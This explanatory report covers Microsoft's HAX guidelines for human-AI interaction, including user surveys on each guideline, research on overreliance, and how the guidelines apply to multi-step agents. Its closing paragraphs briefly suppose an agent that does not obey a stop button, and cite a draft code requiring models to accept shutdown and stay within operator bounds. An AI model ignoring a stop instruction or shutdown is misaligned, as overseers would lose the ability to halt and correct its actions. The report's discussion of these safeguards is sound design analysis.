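No comparable study exists of the HAX Toolkit's users. The closest substitute is a study of Google's People + AI Guidebook by Yildirim and colleagues, who interviewed 31 designers, user researchers and product managers from 14 organisations, 16 of whom worked at Google. Interviewees often used the guidebook to change how their colleagues worked, although the researchers had expected to hear mainly about product design. One gave a talk based on it to between 60 and 80 designers and managers. Others used it to agree on a common vocabulary with engineers, or to win arguments, since a recommendation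 tied to a published principle was harder to dismiss as personal taste.

Interviewees' main complaint was that the guidebook helped them improve an AI feature but not decide what to build. One product manager described a data science team trying to predict when all of a search engine's results had loaded. User research then showed that people cared only about the first three. Several interviewees remembered projects that had failed or been cancelled because nobody had established a need for them. Some teams had made their own lists of what AI can do, such as predict, recommend or automate, to give designers and managers a starting point.

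This gap is probably wider in Microsoft's material. Google has a chapter on user needs, and people still wanted more help. The 18 guidelines have no equivalent, and the Workbook starts from a product already proposed. Angulo Lopez's team did discover in a Workbook session that its solution would not work for users, but that came from having everyone in the room, since none of the five steps includes checking for this.

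Interviewees also wanted examples from their own field, and one who worked on medical diagnosis asked for examples from medical imaging. They wanted ways to measure whether following the guidance had improved a product. Although they were another company's users, most had noticed serious problems only during testing or after launch, as Microsoft reported of its own teams.

People used the chapter on data least, because most of them worked with models that somebody else had trained. Of the 20 interviewees who were not in lead roles, only three had helped to collect the original training data. A team that uses a model trained by others can fill in the Workbook's estimates for data and AI, but it may have little power to act on them.

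Yildirim and colleagues recruited only existing users of the guidebook, who may be unusually fond of such resources, and could not recruit any engineers or data scientists. Google funded the work, its legal department helped approve the manuscript, and two of the five authors had helped develop industry guidelines of this kind. These ties make the complaints more credible than the praise. The researchers saw no difference between users inside and outside Google, which makes it somewhat more likely that the complaints also apply to other companies' guidance.

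### The toolkit in 2026

Microsoft still offers all the tools, but it has changed some of them very little. It last edited the web pages for the Playbook and the design patterns in May 2023. It revised the Workbook's page in February 2026, but the spreadsheet's web address still includes the date May 2021, so teams may be downloading the launch version. In July 2026 Microsoft still described the Playbook as a preview for natural-language products such as conversational agents and text prediction. A team building another kind of product, such as a photo organiser, would have to extend the Playbook's code, which Microsoft allows.

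The Design Library has changed more. In 2021, Vorvoreanu hoped it would become a community library that outsiders would keep adding to. It now includes examples from generative AI products, including Google's Gemini and Hugging Chat, but most of the examples for G1, G2 and G4 ("Show contextually relevant information") come from Microsoft's own software, especially Copilot and the Office programs. Several newer entries under G2, including "AI critiques" and "visual uncertainty highlighting", do not belong to any of the 34 patterns.

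## What users gain, and the test of generative AI, 2022 to 2026

The practitioners who tested the guidelines in 2018 judged products on users' behalf, whereas Li and colleagues asked users directly, in 18 studies, one for each guideline. Building two working versions of every product would have cost too much, so they ran factorial surveys, in which people read short product descriptions (vignettes) that differ in controlled ways and rate the products.

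### How the surveys worked

Each participant read vignettes about two fictional office products, such as slide editors or email programs. The products, called Kelso and Ione, were identical except that one followed a guideline and the other broke it. In the survey on G1 ("Make clear what the system can do"), both had a feature that coached people as they rehearsed a presentation. One listed what it would comment on, including speaking speed and filler words such as "um", while users of the other were told only that it would improve their style.

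The team also varied how well the AI worked. Some participants read that both products made mistakes but worked well most of the time, and the rest read that both worked well only sometimes. If following a guideline makes up for weak AI, it should matter more to people who read about the weaker version.

After each description, participants rated the product on 13 seven-point scales covering their feelings (such as being in control), their trust and the product's quality. They then saw the two descriptions side by side, chose a product and explained why. Li and colleagues recruited 72 to 74 people per survey through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and accepted only those who had used the kind of software described. They discarded two failed surveys and everyone who failed an attention check. Of the remaining 1,043 people, 904 (87%) preferred the product that followed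 the guideline.

### How large the differences were

To measure the effect on the ratings, Li and colleagues used generalized eta squared (η²G). It estimates how much of the variation in ratings comes from following or breaking the guideline, and most of the rest comes from differences between people. When the same people rate two products, it is approximately

η²G = d² / (d² + 4)

Here d is the gap between the two average ratings divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much people's ratings of one product vary. Li and colleagues disregard values below 0.02 and call effects small from 0.02, medium from 0.13 and large from 0.26. By the formula, these thresholds correspond to gaps of about 0.3, 0.8 and 1.2 standard deviations.

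| Guideline | What the product that followed it did | Share who preferred it | One effect on the ratings (η²G) |
|---|---|---|---|
| G3. Time services based on context | Held back email notifications when the user seemed busy | 81% | Feeling in control, 0.16 |
| G4. Show contextually relevant information | Defined acronyms as the user's workplace uses them | 61% | None of 0.02 or more |
| G6. Mitigate social biases | Included women and people of colour in pictures of chief executives and doctors | 94% | Trust, 0.30 |
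| G9. Support efficient correction | Let users change a suggested slide layout | 93% | Feeling in control, 0.32 |
| G11. Make clear why the system did what it did | Offered an explanation of suggested charts | 98% | Trust, 0.14 |
| G12. Remember recent interactions | Listed recent files when the user attached one | 87% | Usefulness, 0.02 |
| G17. Provide global controls | Let users mark a contact as always important | 89% | Feeling in control, 0.10 |

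For correction, the two products' average ratings for control were about 1.4 standard deviations apart, a very large gap. But people could also clearly prefer one product while rating the two almost the same. Most people liked the list of recent files, for example, but it barely raised their rating of usefulness and raised no other ratings.

The overall figure of 87% is easy to overrate. In several surveys, the product that followed the guideline simply had a useful button that the other lacked, and few people turn down such a button when it has no drawback. In the survey for G7 ("Support efficient invocation"), 97% of participants preferred the product with a button for calling up slide suggestions. In the one for G8 ("Support efficient dismissal"), 92% preferred the product with a button for closing them.

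In the survey on G4, following the guideline had a drawback. The product that followed it showed only the workplace meaning of an acronym, while the other product always used a standard dictionary. Of the 26 people who preferred the dictionary, 11 found the workplace version too limiting, and six worried about errors or did not trust the software to choose.

Each survey used its own product and story, so these figures are not evidence that correction matters more than context. A different example of G4 might have done much better. Li and colleagues rule out comparisons between guidelines for this reason, although they also write that the results support G6 to G9 "strongly and enthusiastically".

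### Privacy and control

Some participants rejected a product because it seemed to watch them. Three people thought the email program that held back notifications must be tracking them, and four had privacy concerns about the workplace acronyms. In the survey on G12, one person did not want an email program "looking at what I'm working on". These numbers are small, but participants raised privacy unprompted, since none of the rating scales covered it. Li and colleagues suggest including the global controls of G17 when applying guidelines that rely on passive data collection, such as G3, G4, G12 and G13 ("Learn from user behavior").

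Participants also disagreed about what control means. On average, they felt more in control when the email program decided when to interrupt them, but five preferred constant notifications because they wanted to make that decision themselves. A setting would satisfy both groups, which is another reason to pair G3 with G17.

### Why two surveys failed

For G2 ("Make clear how well the system can do what it can do"), one product introduced its slide designs with "Here are designs you might like" and the other with "Here are designs you will like". Of the 60 people who passed the attention check, 22 could not tell the descriptions apart, and another 20 noticed the wording but did not take it as a sign of how well the product worked. A practitioner in the 2019 study had accepted similar wording as a clear application of G2, so wording that satisfies a professional evaluator may give users no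 idea how often the AI is wrong.

The survey on G16 ("Convey the consequences of user actions") failed because both products followed the guideline to some extent. When users clicked like or dislike, one product displayed a message and the other briefly changed the button's colour. Most participants took the colour change as feedback too, and 17 of 62 preferred it to the message. Li and colleagues had tested each version of every vignette on five people without finding either problem, so product teams that test a design on a handful of users may miss similar problems.

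### What a description can show

Earlier research found that attitudes in factorial surveys predict behaviour, but Li and colleagues accept that reading about a product cannot replace using it for weeks. This limitation was clearest when they tried to vary the AI's quality, which rarely changed the effect of a guideline. The difference reached even a small effect size only for G13, where people who read that a product could learn from them were somewhat more forgiving of poor performance. For the other guidelines, the researchers suspect that one sentence about mistakes could not convey the frustration of living with them. The surveys therefore provide little evidence about whether good interaction design can compensate for unreliable AI.

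The participants also viewed AI more favourably than the American public did, and 82% of the 1,043 supported its development. About two thirds had some background in computing. People who distrust AI might have objected more often to products that learn from their behaviour.

Vorvoreanu and Amershi helped write both the guidelines and this study, and the team chose scenarios that would bring out each guideline as strongly as possible. That favours the guidelines, but the team also published the weak result for G4 and explained both failures in detail, which makes its favourable results easier to believe.

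Averages can also hide differences between users. Anderson, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Diverse Humans and Human-AI Interaction*, reanalysed the answers of 1,016 participants, who had also filled in a 36-question survey about how they approach technology. It covered five "cognitive styles":

- attitude to risk;
- confidence with computers;
- motivation, from wanting a result to enjoying the technology itself;
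- whether people gather information thoroughly or selectively;
- whether they learn step by step or by tinkering.

Following a guideline sometimes helped people at both ends of a scale equally, and sometimes helped one end more. In other cases, a gap between the two ends remained even when the product followed the guideline. Anderson and colleagues found such patterns in 15 of the 16 usable experiments and for all five styles. The styles also clustered statistically by gender, and by gender and age together. With five styles and only about 65 people per experiment, they made many comparisons between small groups, so the count of 15 is weaker evidence than it looks. It is still a good reason for a team to test with cautious users as well as people who enjoy trying new software.

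### Trust without grounds

The most troubling result concerns G11, which almost everyone liked. The vignette mentioned that an explanation of the suggested charts was available but did not include it. Participants nevertheless trusted the product more, rated it as more reliable, and even thought it performed better (0.15), although both descriptions gave the same account of its performance.

Other cues had similar effects, though they gave people no evidence that the AI was right. The survey on G5 ("Match relevant social norms") compared a writing assistant that politely suggested changes with one that used the message "You made a mistake". Most people preferred the polite product, but 13 of the 18 who chose the blunt one liked its tone. One thought it sounded confident, "which makes me trust it more than I trust myself". In the survey on G1, some participants took a specific list of features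 as a sign that the product could do more.

This matters more for generative AI, which produces new text, images or code. A driver can often see that a suggested route is wrong, but an invented figure in a fluent summary looks like a real one. Making mistakes easier to correct (G9) only helps users who notice them.

### Microsoft's guidance on overreliance

Overreliance means accepting AI output that is wrong or incomplete. Microsoft's *Overreliance on AI Risk Identification and Mitigation Framework* (Passi, Dhanorkar and colleagues, 2025) addresses it in products whose output draws on a reliable source, such as a database or web search results. A team begins by asking what mistakes its product can make, how easily users can spot them, what harm would follow and which users are most at risk. People who are new to a task or know little about AI tend to rely on it too much. A more accurate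 product is not necessarily safer, because rare mistakes can be harder to detect than frequent ones.

The team then works towards three goals: helping users form a realistic idea of the system, signalling when they should check the output, and making checking easier. Microsoft reuses G1, G2 and G11 for the first goal, but none of the 18 guidelines is devoted to either of the others. For signals, Microsoft suggests highlighting words the model generated with low confidence, asking users to confirm a result, or having the AI criticise its own answer. Sources and explanations can make checking easier if they are accurate and easy to find.

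Vorvoreanu, Passi and colleagues (2025) write in *Fostering appropriate reliance on GenAI* that the three goals come from barriers they observed in multiple studies, and that the framework follows the process they used on various products. Experiments by other researchers support some of the measures. In a review of this research, Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu (2024) report that overreliance falls when explanations help people verify an answer, when the AI expresses uncertainty in the first person, and when it criticises its own output. A sentence beginning "I'm not sure, but" is much easier to notice than the word "might" in the failed survey on G2.

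Microsoft also warns that many of these measures can backfire. *Fostering appropriate reliance on large language models*, by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, examines this problem in the type of AI behind chatbots. In a controlled experiment with 308 people, explanations made participants rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. Participants relied less on incorrect answers when the system provided sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. Sources therefore look like the better aid, but Microsoft cautions that their mere presence can also increase trust. People may feel reassured by a link without opening it, and so miss a mistake that the source could have helped them catch.

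A product team could easily overlook this kind of harm. Let q be the share of AI answers that are correct, a the share of correct answers that users accept, and b the share of incorrect answers that they accept. Users then judge the AI correctly in this share of cases:

q × a + (1 − q) × (1 − b)

Suppose, with invented figures, that an AI is right 90% of the time. Without explanations, users accept 80% of its correct answers and 40% of its wrong ones. Adding explanations raises those rates to 90% and 50%. The share of correct judgements rises from 78% to 86%, even though users accept more of the wrong answers. Microsoft recommends measuring users' accuracy, speed and satisfaction, and a team that does so should report accuracy separately for correct and incorrect AI output.

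### Agents that act over many steps

An agent carries out a task in many steps and chooses most of them itself. For example, one might answer a company's backlog of customer emails, look up orders and issue refunds. Microsoft considers the risk of overreliance higher when AI can act before the user can review the action, and this agent could do that hundreds of times a day.

Several guidelines still apply to agents, but designers must do more to meet them. Closing a list of slide suggestions (G8) doesn't change the slides, but stopping the agent halfway leaves some customers with replies and others without, so the user needs a record of what it has done as well as a stop button. Correction (G9) often has to come before the action, because the user can't unsend an email. The participants who valued correction so highly were thinking of a slide layout, which they could change at any time.

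G10 ("Scope services when in doubt") is harder to apply to agents that take many steps, because a small chance of error at each step becomes a large chance of error over the whole task. If an agent has a 98% chance of getting each step right, and its mistakes are independent, the chance of completing 50 steps without a mistake is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. If it asked the user only when it was less than 95% sure of the next step, it would never ask, yet it would usually make at least one mistake. If it asked at every step, it would save the user little work and would violate G3 ("Time services based on context").

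Horvitz's threshold offers a way to decide whether an agent should act or ask first. The agent should act if its confidence that the user wants the action is above C / (B + C), where B is the benefit of a wanted action and C is the harm of an unwanted one. For a draft reply that the user will read anyway, B and C might be equal, so the agent should go ahead if it is more than 50% sure. If a wrong refund does 99 times as much harm as a right one does good, the threshold is 99%, and an agent that is 98% sure should ask first. In the survey on G10, 94% of participants preferred an autocomplete feature that offered several words when it was unsure. Picking a word takes only a moment, so the result does not show how many questions people would tolerate from an agent.

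The 18 guidelines also leave gaps. Neither G16 nor G18 ("Notify users about changes") requires an agent to tell users what it is about to change in their files or accounts, or to report side effects afterwards. No guideline covers an agent that passes part of its work to another agent.

Microsoft addresses delegation in the *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, a draft that Microsoft AI published on 14 September 2026 to set out how its own models should behave. *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (Gibson, 2026) reports that the models must stay within the bounds that operators set, keep their reasoning visible and accept shutdown by authorised people. Any agents to which they delegate work must observe at least the same limits. *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that Microsoft was not yet training models on the draft and planned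 to apply a revised version from 2027. The code complements the guidelines because a designer can follow G8 by adding a stop button, but the button works only if the agent obeys it.
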